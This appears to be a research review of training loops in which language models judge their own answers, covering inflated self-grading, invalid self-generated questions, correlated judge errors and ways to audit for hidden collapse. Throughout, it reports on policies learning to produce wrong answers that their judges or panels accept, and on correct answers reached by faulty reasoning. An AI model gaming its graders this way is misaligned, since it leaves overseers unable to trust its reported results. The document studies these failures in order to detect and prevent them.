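A judge can reinforce errors on some questions and still be good on average. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The odds of a typical error then fall by two thirds each round. But these rates are averages, and on some questions the judge may accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. Those errors grow while the others shrink, so after several rounds most of the remaining errors are ones the judge fails to detect. In real training, however, learning from correct labels on other questions can sometimes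 fix an error that the judge keeps approving.

### New errors, firmer errors and lost knowledge

Training a model on its own judgments can add new errors, make the model more confident in old ones, or remove correct answers that it could give only occasionally. Studies usually report averages that combine these changes. To separate them, researchers need to ask the model the same questions many times before and after training. The table shows what each change might look like in 100 sampled answers to one question.

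| Change | Samples with the correct answer | Samples with the most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| New error | 60 → 30 | 40 → 70 |
| Old error held more firmly | 0 → 0 | 60 → 95 |
| Rare knowledge lost | 5 → 0 | 50 → 50 |

Testing only the model's most likely answer would detect the new error but miss the other two changes. Measuring confidence would reveal the firmer error, and a test that allows many attempts would reveal the lost knowledge. For example, Tan and colleagues saw eight-attempt scores drop after vote training, which is a sign of lost knowledge. Sumit and colleagues found extra mistakes in the most confident fifth of answers, which could be new errors, firmer old ones or both.

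### Facts that disappear from fluent text

The clearest measurements of lost factual knowledge come from repeated training without a judge. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The names were random, so the model could not have learned the facts beforehand. The text mentioned each of the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times and each of the 1,000 most obscure about once. Le then trained a series of small language models (OPT-125m), each on a mixture of true statements and text that the previous model had written.

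When 30% of the statements in each generation's text were true, the later models got 19% of the facts right, compared with 55% for models trained only on true statements. Each model in this comparison started again from the original weights, so it could learn the facts only from the text.

Le describes the process with a formula for the share of facts that survive from one generation to the next:

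known_next = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − u) · known_now

φ is the share of facts that fresh text supplies, σ is the chance that a fact survives being passed on in the model's own writing, and u is the chance that the fact changes in the world. If a model trains only on its own text, φ is zero. With σ at 0.8 and no facts changing, about a third of the original facts then remain after five rounds. When Le set φ and σ using the runs in which no facts changed, the formula predicted accuracy in a changing world to within about 2 percentage points on average for moderately common facts.

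It worked poorly for models that continued from their predecessor's weights, as the policy in most self-judging loops does. Those models kept far more knowledge, 65% of the facts in the same setting, but more of what they kept was outdated. When each person had a 40% chance of moving to another city between generations, these models named a former city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for models that started afresh.

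Another of Le's experiments comes closer to self-judgment. OPT-125m wrote text in the style of Wikipedia, and the loop kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the training text contained 5% as many of the rarer words as at the start, compared with 57% when the loop kept a random half. A rare name or term makes a sentence less likely, so a filter based on the model's own probabilities removes such sentences first. With a simpler model that only counted word sequences, the same filter had almost the same effect as random selection.

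A common claim about such training is that a model still writes fluently after it has started to get facts wrong. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the main danger of synthetic text, citing earlier work on "knowledge collapse", but its own small training test found no loss of accuracy caused by synthetic text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested grammar and retained knowledge separately after five stages of training on accumulated synthetic text. A modified training loss did better than the standard one overall, especially at preserving facts. This fits the idea that factual knowledge is more fragile than grammar, but it does not establish which fails first.

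Fluency does not always last. After twelve generations, Le's word-counting model produced strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected". If a judge selected the text, fluency would probably outlast accuracy, because a judge can reject a broken sentence on sight but needs knowledge to reject a false one. Many factual errors would then remain in fluent text. The self-rewarding loop of 2024 weakly supports this, since its win rate rose while its factual scores fell slightly.

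There is little evidence on models that judge their own factual answers over several rounds of training, and not all of it shows harm. For example, Zhou found no inflated approval on TruthfulQA. More detailed evidence comes from agents that learn through a memory rather than weight updates.

### Self-graded memories

An agent with a memory stores its past attempts, grades each one, and consults similar attempts when it gets a new task. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) examines what happens when the agent assigns the grades without access to correct answers. The model's weights stay fixed, but a wrong answer with a good grade can still influence later work.

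The researchers first had three commercial models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. The problem therefore extends beyond small open models, but these false-positive rates can't be used to rank the three, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for each. When the agent chose memories by grade, it tended to reuse wrong memories more often the more inflated their grades were.

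Inflated grades can make an agent reuse wrong answers much more often. Suppose an agent retrieves memories with probability proportional to exp(grade/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high grades. T is 0.5, and the memory holds 90 correct and 10 wrong answers. If the agent graded correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, wrong answers would make up 1.5% of retrievals. If it graded every answer 1, they would make up 10%. An agent that retrieves memories by similarity alone avoids this effect, but it may still be more likely to copy a wrong memory that has a good grade.

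The factual tests measured only how the agents graded and reused answers. To study the feedback over time, Asadolahi and colleagues had an agent turn 1,534 questions into database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts with their grades, then wrote, graded and stored a new query. A program compared each query's results with those of a correct query, but the agent never saw this comparison.

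The agent made more errors when more of the memories it trusted were wrong. If p is the wrong share of its trusted memories, its error rate was roughly

e = 0.32 + 0.38·p

The agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones, so the wrong share of newly trusted memories is

p_new = 0.76·e / (0.76·e + 0.90·(1 − e))

If the agent starts with no wrong memories, one pass through these formulas puts the share of wrong memories at 28%. These wrong memories cause further errors, which raise the share to 39%, then 43%, and eventually 45%. The researchers observed 42%. Lenient grading without this feedback would explain only the first 28%. The formulas are simplified and use measurements from the same agent that produced the 42%, so the close match is more a check on the explanation than a new prediction. The link between wrong memories and errors also held among questions of similar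 difficulty, which makes it less likely that hard questions caused both.

The agent still did better with the self-graded memory than with no memory, answering 54.0% of questions correctly instead of 52.4%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a program lowered the grades of suspicious memories, such as queries that failed to run or that contained a name absent from the question. Such a name can be a sign that the agent copied from a different task, so that an old error led to a new one. These figures are averages over two runs, and the correction helped in both. Factual answers offer fewer signs of this kind, because a false statement doesn't produce an error message as a broken query does.

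### When the model also writes the questions

In the loops described so far, the questions usually came from people or an existing dataset. *R-Zero* (2025) uses a model to generate them as well. It starts with two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver, and trains them in turn. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the most common one, which is meant to produce problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The loop then keeps the questions for which 30% to 80% of the answers match the most common one, and trains the solver with that answer as the pseudo-label.

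VentureBeat reported that the labels' accuracy, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round of the loop to 63% in the third. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite the same fall in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, along with a fall from 72% to 61% in VisPlay, a similar system that writes questions about images. In their own study, human raters checked 500 generated questions about images and found that 24% of majority-vote labels and 18% of a model judge's labels were wrong.

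Label accuracy can fall without the solver getting worse, because the questioner's task is to write harder problems, and votes are less reliable on those. But the solver still learns from the labels, and by the third round more than a third of them were wrong.

Some of the questions had no correct answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, drew 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each was valid. Invalid questions had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter were judged valid.

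By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter. This is probably because clear questions often get nearly unanimous answers, so the filter removes them as too easy, while ambiguous questions divide the solver's votes just as difficult ones do. Agreement measures the solver's uncertainty, which can come from a bad question as well as a hard one.

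Invalid questions can train a solver to make unstated assumptions. Suppose the questioner asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 5 and 7 but gives no angle. If most of the solver's attempts assume a right angle between those sides, the pseudo-label becomes 17.5. Training then rewards the attempts that made this assumption and gives no reward to an attempt that points out the missing angle.

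Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm the solver by training Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of the same 1,273 questions. Both versions included 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second version while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two runs progressed similarly at first and then diverged. The model trained on the repaired version finished with an average of 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the model trained on the original. Before training, the model scored 46.17, so training with 40% invalid questions barely improved it.

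This is good evidence that invalid questions reduce what a solver gains. It does not show that they cause the whole decline, or that deleting them would work as well as repairing them, since the repairs also used a stronger model. Over a longer run, R-Zero's average peaked at 49.10 in round three, and by round ten it was 11.57 points below the untrained model.

Repetition may also have contributed. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted a sample of round-five questions by the mathematics they required, and three types made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero penalises repeated wording, but its similarity measure split the most common type into 22 groups because the questions used different words or numbers. A solver could therefore practise the same type of problem many times while R-Zero counted the questions as varied.

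### Can a loop tolerate wrong labels?

Bad questions do not always ruin a training loop. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write and answer questions about unlabelled photographs and diagrams. In their main method, the current solver also judges whether each question can be answered from the image and whether the majority answer is correct. The loop trains only on examples that pass both checks.

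Without this judge, the share of examples with a valid question and a correct label fell steadily. Many questions asked for a guess at a quantity that could not be determined from the image. The solver answers such questions inconsistently, so they receive a high reward for difficulty. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks before training and after 60 steps, with and without the judge.

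| Model | Before | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.17 | 44.85 | 51.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.38 | 56.19 | 57.37 |

When training ran without the judge, fewer than 10% of the examples late in training were both valid and correct for the older Qwen2.5-VL, and the model's score fell below its starting point. For Qwen3-VL the share was about 30%, but the model's score still rose by almost three points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a majority vote can teach a model something even when many labels are wrong, and that working through an imperfect question still exercises useful skills. They also warn that wrong labels can damage training as they accumulate. Adding the judge improved the results for both models.

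The judge shared the solver's weights, but its performance did not clearly deteriorate during training. Going by the labels of a separate model, Qwen3.5-Plus, the judge caught about 90% of the bad examples, and about 70% of those it rejected were in fact bad. If 50 of 100 examples were bad, the judge would remove 45 of them along with about 19 good ones, leaving about 36 examples, of which 5 would be bad. Losing good examples is acceptable because the loop can always write more. The researchers did not let the questioner judge its own questions, which gave it less opportunity to exploit the reward. The run lasted only 60 steps, and model judges measured both the quality of the examples and the final scores.

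Labels can even improve from round to round. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyRL, a method that first trains a model on 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with known answers. The model then labels 18,000 harder problems. It accepts a label when repeated attempts agree, re-examines cases of moderate disagreement, and leaves the most uncertain problems for a later round. Over three rounds, the attempts agreed more and the labels became more accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.5 to 45.3 after the first round and 50.6 after the third, compared with 49.5 when it was trained on correct answers to all the problems.

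EasyRL kept the 2,000 known answers in its training data in every round, so the model never trained only on its own labels. It also used a fixed set of problems that the model had not written. R-Zero changed its questions every round and gave its questioner more reward for making the solver uncertain. Given these differences, the opposite trends in label accuracy don't contradict each other. Removing EasyRL's initial training on known answers lowered the 7B model's final average by 3.5 points, so those answers helped, but the method did not depend on them entirely.

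### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Yu and colleagues describe one problem that their model failed in the first round and solved in the third. In the second round, one of its attempts reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning, and a program that compares final answers would have counted it as a success.

Errors can go unseen when two mistakes cancel out or when a bad method happens to give the right answer. For example, a pupil can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. On the first problem, a reward for the final answer is the same for this method as for proper division, and the error shows up only on a problem where the method fails.

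Training on final answers can make faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer more common, even as accuracy improves. Suppose 50% of a policy's solutions are sound, 10% reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and 40% reach a wrong answer. The optimal policy under the training objective multiplies the probability of every rewarded solution by the same factor, so sound solutions still outnumber faulty ones with right answers five to one. As wrong answers disappear, accuracy approaches 100%, but the share of solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning rises from 10% to nearly 17%. This assumes that the labels are correct. If a model judging its own answers approves wrong ones, training also reinforces the reasoning behind them.

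Grading only a model's result can leave faulty reasoning undetected, as an experiment in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers trained a model to check mathematical proofs. It wrote an analysis of each proof and scored the proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or 0 if it had a fatal flaw. At first, the model's reward depended on how close this score was to a human expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score for made-up reasons.

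To address this, Shao and colleagues used expert ratings of the analyses to train another model to judge whether the flaws the checker reported were real and justified its score. When they included this judgment in the checker's reward, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores agreed with the experts' no better than before. A test of the scores alone would have shown no difference. The quality ratings came from the model that judges analyses, not directly from people, and they concerned reviews of proofs. The experiment does not measure how many correct answers in a self-judging loop were reached through faulty steps.

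### A judge that is itself checked

Proofs have no final number to compare, so Shao and colleagues used their checker to train a model that writes them. They noticed that when this model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found mistakes. They changed the reward to depend on both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (agreement with the checker) × (quality of the self-analysis)

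The checker scores the proof. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the score the model gives itself and the checker's score. The table shows the result when the self-analysis is otherwise high quality.

| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The model gets more reward for admitting a failure than for claiming success instead, and a high self-grade earns nothing unless the checker agrees. Africa and Ting did the opposite in their experiment, using a model's own grade as its reward.

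The checker also had to keep up with an improving proof writer. Human experts scored the first proofs, which came from a pool of 17,503 competition problems. Later, the system produced several analyses of each new proof and checked whether the flaws they reported were real. If enough analyses gave the lowest score and their reported flaws were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. Uncertain cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures.

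Human experts graded the final results and found that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The system used a large amount of computation, refining many candidate proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs.

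These results show that a model can learn to judge its own reasoning well, at least in mathematics and after training on expert scores. However, the automatic labelling marks a proof as correct when no check finds a flaw. If each check had an independent 10% chance of noticing a certain mistake, all 64 checks would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the checker can't recognise that kind of mistake, every check will miss it, and the flawed proof will be used as an example of a correct one in the next round.

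## Can a second judge, or several, catch what the first one misses?

Extra judges help if their mistakes differ. Suppose each of three judges accepts half of a policy's wrong answers, and a panel accepts an answer only when all three do. If the judges err independently, the panel accepts one in eight wrong answers (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three accept the same half, the panel also accepts half, the same as a single judge would.

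Judges on real panels usually share some errors but not all. Suppose a panel passes an answer only if all three judges accept it. Half the wrong answers contain obvious mistakes, and each judge accepts 10% of these. The other half look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those. Each judge accepts half the wrong answers overall. If the judges err independently within each group, the panel accepts 0.1% of the obvious mistakes and 73% of the plausible answers, or about 37% of all wrong answers. If training then made every wrong answer plausible, the panel would accept 73% of them.

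A strict panel also rejects more correct answers. Three independent judges that each accept 95% of correct answers would together accept only 86%.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some wrong options seem plausible to almost everyone, so agreement above the random rate is to be expected. The cause of a shared mistake hardly matters in a training loop, because a judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it.

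Correlated errors reduce what a panel is worth. A standard formula converts n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, that had to pick the better of two answers. Their ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The figure describes how much averaging the votes reduces random variation. It does not predict how often the majority is right.

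Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three count as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of commercial models and those of small open models was only 0.07, so adding five open models to a panel of six commercial ones doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models were much weaker judges, and the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

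Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Some of the errors the judges shared may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the nine judges were still equivalent to only two independent ones.

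Votes on facts have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often went to that option.

### Checking another family's answers

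Even so, a judge from another family can be better than a model checking itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They had models check their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. They measured how much higher the accuracy of the accepted solutions was than the accuracy of all solutions. For example, if a model solves 60 of 100 problems and the checker accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the wrong ones, it accepts 54 correct solutions and 16 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 77%, a gain of 17 percentage points.

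Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers and least when they checked their own. A checker accepted more wrong solutions the more they resembled its own. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own mistakes but better at checking answers from other families. Checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

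Part of the advantage may come from how the comparison works. The gain cannot exceed the solver's error rate, so a strong model has few mistakes to catch when it checks its own answers and many more when it checks weaker models from other families. Lu and colleagues also did not train any model to satisfy the checkers, so their results cover only answers that had not been optimised to pass.

### Mistakes that carry over to other judges

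To test the effects of such optimisation, Zhou used several judges that had taken no part in the self-play to score the answers Qwen3-4B wrote before and after it. The table shows one run on the full GSM8K test. The panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma accepts an answer only when all three models accept it.

| Judge | False-positive rate before | After | Judge separation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
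| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Panel of three families | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

Although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts, every other judge accepted more of its wrong answers after training. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers and 64% of the correct ones (55% plus the 9-point separation), so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was correct. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, which accepted 57% of the wrong answers. Across the three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

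Shared mistakes explain only part of the panel's failure. At the error rates in the table, three independent judges would all have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training (0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764) and 47% after. The real panel accepted 44% before and 55% after. Most of the wrong answers it accepted after training would therefore have passed three independent judges too, because each judge had become so likely to accept these answers.

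The errors also carried over in the other direction. In two of the runs in which Gemma-3-12B inflated its own approval, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the resulting wrong answers, up from 35%. In a run without inflation, it accepted 31%.

A panel of judges can help before a policy has adapted to it. Individually, three judges accepted between 26% and 60% of the faulty programs that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without any self-play. When all three had to agree, they accepted 16%, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent.

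The choice of judge also matters. Wang trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against frozen judges of similar size from three families, setting each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. During training, the false-positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47 for the Qwen judge, from 0.28 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.27 to 0.89 for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Qwen judge had the smallest increase, although it came from the policy's own family. It was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, which may have mattered more than coming from a different family.

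Outside mathematics too, answers that deceive one judge can deceive others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on general requests, using a small judge's scores as the reward. The Llama learned to exploit the judge in a way that also won high scores from two much larger models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The small judge had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's gradings, so it may have picked up its weaknesses from that model, but it had no such link to GPT-4.1.

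### When the panel becomes the reward

Zhou also trained Qwen3-4B on the verdicts of the three-family panel. Averaged over three runs, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 0.41 to 0.73 and its separation fell from 0.36 to 0.06, while accuracy did not change. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that all three judges accepted. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

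Training the policy on Llama's verdicts alone, instead of its own, left a somewhat smaller judge–truth gap (0.40, compared with 0.61). Llama was a stricter judge to begin with, which may explain the smaller gap as much as its different origin does.

### Can a better voting rule help?

Zhou argues that no way of adding up the verdicts can solve the problem if every judge only rates plausibility. Zhou assumes that one quantity, s, describes how plausible a wrong answer looks to all the judges. Judge i accepts the answer with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and the judges decide independently for any given s.

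Now take any voting rule under which an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection. Unanimity, simple majority and weighted votes are all of this kind. The panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer, h(s), then never falls as s rises. If the rule accepts whenever all the judges do, it also follows that

h(s) ≥ q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s)

When three judges each accept an answer with probability 0.95, the panel accepts it with probability at least 0.86, whatever voting rule it uses. So training that makes wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the panel's false-positive rate.

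Panels can still be useful despite this result. A strict rule can reject more mistakes than a single judge does, as it did with the programs. The lower bound is also weak when one judge remains hard to convince. It does not cover a judge that must commit to its own answer first, since that judge's verdict need not depend on how plausible the policy's answer looks.

The assumption of one shared signal fits Zhou's data fairly well. If it holds, the judges should tend to accept the same wrong answers, and their false-positive rates should rise together. The three panel members' acceptances were correlated at 0.29 to 0.38. After training, all three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from independent judges. The false-positive rates of all five judges also rose. But several overlapping signals, such as a tidy layout and numbers of a sensible size, could produce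 the same pattern.

Other panels look less uniform. The near-zero correlation between the errors of commercial and small open models is hard to explain if a single signal sways them all. Hossain and colleagues also found groups of judges in their panel that failed together while others did not. Removing one such group corrected 104 of the 319 verdicts that the majority had got wrong on one dataset. Finding the group required known answers, and the count leaves out any correct verdicts that its removal might have reversed. Still, the result suggests that judges can have separate weaknesses, so the single signal is better treated as an approximation for Zhou's judges than as a general rule.

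### Pooling answers instead of verdicts

Tan and colleagues had more success with several models by using them to answer the questions rather than to rate a shown answer. In their method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B each write eight solutions to a problem. The method pools the 16 final answers and rewards each solution according to

reward = (1 − α) × (its answer's share of the pool) + α × (1 if its answer is the most common, otherwise 0)

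where α is roughly the share of the most common answer, adjusted for how confident the copies were in it. Suppose five of the first copy's solutions give 12 and three give 15, while the second copy gives 12 once and 15 seven times. The first copy's own vote would reward 12. In the pool, 15 leads by ten to six. Ignoring the adjustment, α is 0.625, and solutions with 15 earn 0.86 while those with 12 earn 0.14.

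The method also leaves out some solutions when it updates the models, especially those that give the leading answer when its lead is weak. Each copy trains on a different subset of the problems, which helps keep the two from becoming alike. At the end, the method merges them into a single model.

After training on the DAPO problems, RLER's merged model averaged 37.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on true answers reached 38.9%, and the best single-model method, *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reached 35.3%. In relative terms, RLER scored 6.2% higher than Co-rewarding and 3.6% lower than training on true answers. Co-rewarding takes its pseudo-labels from the model's answers to a reworded question or from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. Like RLER, it doesn't rely only on the current model's answers to the same question.

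The contrast with Zhou's panel probably arises because judges on a panel all read the policy's solution, whereas the copies in RLER each answer the problem themselves. A convincing presentation can influence every judge, but nothing one RLER copy writes can change the other's answer to that problem. A wrong answer gains support from both copies only if each reaches it separately, and its presentation earns no reward. The single-model results from the same experiment offer some support for this explanation, since the judge's reward made the model worse, whereas a vote among its own answers improved it. Comparing RLER with Zhou's panel directly is harder because the two studies differed in training method, problems and how freely the policy could reason.

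Pooling still depends on the copies making different mistakes. In a synthetic arithmetic test with four copies of a smaller Qwen model, accuracy was 57.4% with one model's own vote, 67.6% with a pooled vote, 71.5% with the full method, and 93.2% with training on true answers. On a test of 14 subjects, RLER beat Co-rewarding by only 0.3 points.

The copies may also become more alike. They began with the same weights, and at the start of training on the DAPO problems their pooled vote was only 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy. The advantage grew to 4.9 points about 40% of the way through, then shrank to 2.1 by the end. If it kept shrinking in a longer run, the pool would end up behaving much like one model voting on its own answers.

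## How do you test a loop for hidden collapse?

A loop's own records don't show whether the accepted answers are correct. If a judge accepts 90 of 100 answers, the log is the same whether all 90 are right or only 45. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during training is in general not enough to detect the errors a fixed checker accepts. The table lists five common measures, with an example of what each can miss.

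| Measure that looks healthy | Possible hidden problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score or pass rate | Wrong answers have become more convincing | Zhou: pass rate of 0.94 at 20% accuracy |
| Win rate against another model | Facts and mathematics have got worse | Self-rewarding loop of 2024: win rate doubled, GSM8K score fell by 2.6 points |
| Vote agreement | The policy gives every question the same answer | Rahman and colleagues: final answer of 0 to unrelated science problems |
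| Average accuracy | The most confident answers contain more mistakes | Sumit and colleagues: 24 errors in the top 120 answers, up from 16 |
| Raw ECE | An overconfident model has become more so | Sumit and colleagues: ECE rose by 0.015, calibration drift by 0.049 |

In the vote-agreement example, the policy's reasoning was still sound. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer, the same answer as in every other sample.

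### Why raw ECE misleads

Raw ECE is a poor check on confidence when the model starts out overconfident. The model that Sumit and colleagues studied began 96.3% confident and 57.3% accurate, with an ECE of 0.391. If its confidence had risen to 100% on every question at the same accuracy, its ECE would have risen only to 0.427.

Anything that makes an overconfident model less confident lowers its ECE, whether or not its confidence becomes more trustworthy. In one variant of the loop, Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers. Raw ECE fell by 0.072, but measured from a calibrated start, the model had become 19 percentage points less confident than its accuracy warranted.

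AUROC can also mislead because of rounding. The starting model gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 test questions. If a program stores these figures as ordinary probabilities, many round to the same value. Any change that lowers the model's confidence then breaks the ties and can seem to improve the ranking. Storing exact log-probabilities avoids this.

### Accuracy gains that hid losses

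Average accuracy can rise while other abilities decline. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) found this in an early study of repeated self-training, which trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own answers to questions on common sense, mathematics and programming. The study checked the models' attempts against known answers, so mistakes in judging cannot explain the results. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or slipped. Llama-2-7B, for example, rose from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K.

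The researchers then took the problems that later versions of Mistral-7B solved and the first-round version did not, and gave the first-round version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. Training seemed mostly to have made the model pick more reliably from answers it could already produce. The result means little for the multiple-choice questions, where 64 guesses would find almost any answer, but is informative for mathematics and programming. The model's answers also became less varied in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations they used.

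To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra problems. Accuracy on those problems fell under both methods that included fine-tuning on correct answers. It rose with repeated DPO, but the relative difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems widened. They concluded that the model had improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The wider difference does not establish a loss on complex problems, because it can widen even when accuracy improves on both. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on the easiest problems and from 20% to 22% on the hardest, the relative difference would grow from 0.67 to 0.69.

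An audit can also check for these losses by recording the share of problems the policy solves in at least one of several attempts, and by including questions from a related subject.

### Building and sealing the anchor set

The first step is to build the anchor set. Zhou's main one was the GSM8K test set, where each answer is a number that a program can match exactly. In the coding experiment, a program checked every prompt to make sure no judge saw the hidden tests. Zhou logged a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the questions have not changed.

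The policy may have seen the answers to public tests before the loop began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces some surprising gains that Qwen models made under random rewards to test questions that had leaked into their earlier training data. On newly generated calculation problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random or wrong ones. Some of the anchor questions should therefore be new. Generated arithmetic is easy to check and cannot have leaked, but it tests a narrow skill, so it works best alongside new questions written by people.

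It helps to divide the set into three parts before training begins: one to calibrate the starting model, a larger one to check each round, and a reserve that stays unused until the loop has finished.

### Measurements before training

The next step is to calibrate the starting model once and use that calibration in every round. Sumit and colleagues fitted the rescaling factor on each random half of the test questions in turn and measured confidence on the other half, so they never assessed a question with a factor fitted on it. The raw confidence was so extreme that the average factor was 10.5. On a question with two options, dividing the scores by 10.5 turns a confidence of 99.9999% into 79% and 99% into 61%.

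The judge also needs a check before training. Zhou proposes a simple risk score:

risk = false-positive rate × (1 − accuracy)

This score is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Zhou reports that settings with higher scores later show more inflated approval, but the pattern fails for one of the four Qwen3 sizes. The 8B model had the lowest score, at 0.441 × 0.680 = 0.30, and ended with the second-largest gap, at 0.62. Its judge was strict at first, but during training the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. A high score is therefore a reason for concern, but when accuracy is low, a low score is only weak evidence that the loop is safe.

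### What to record each round

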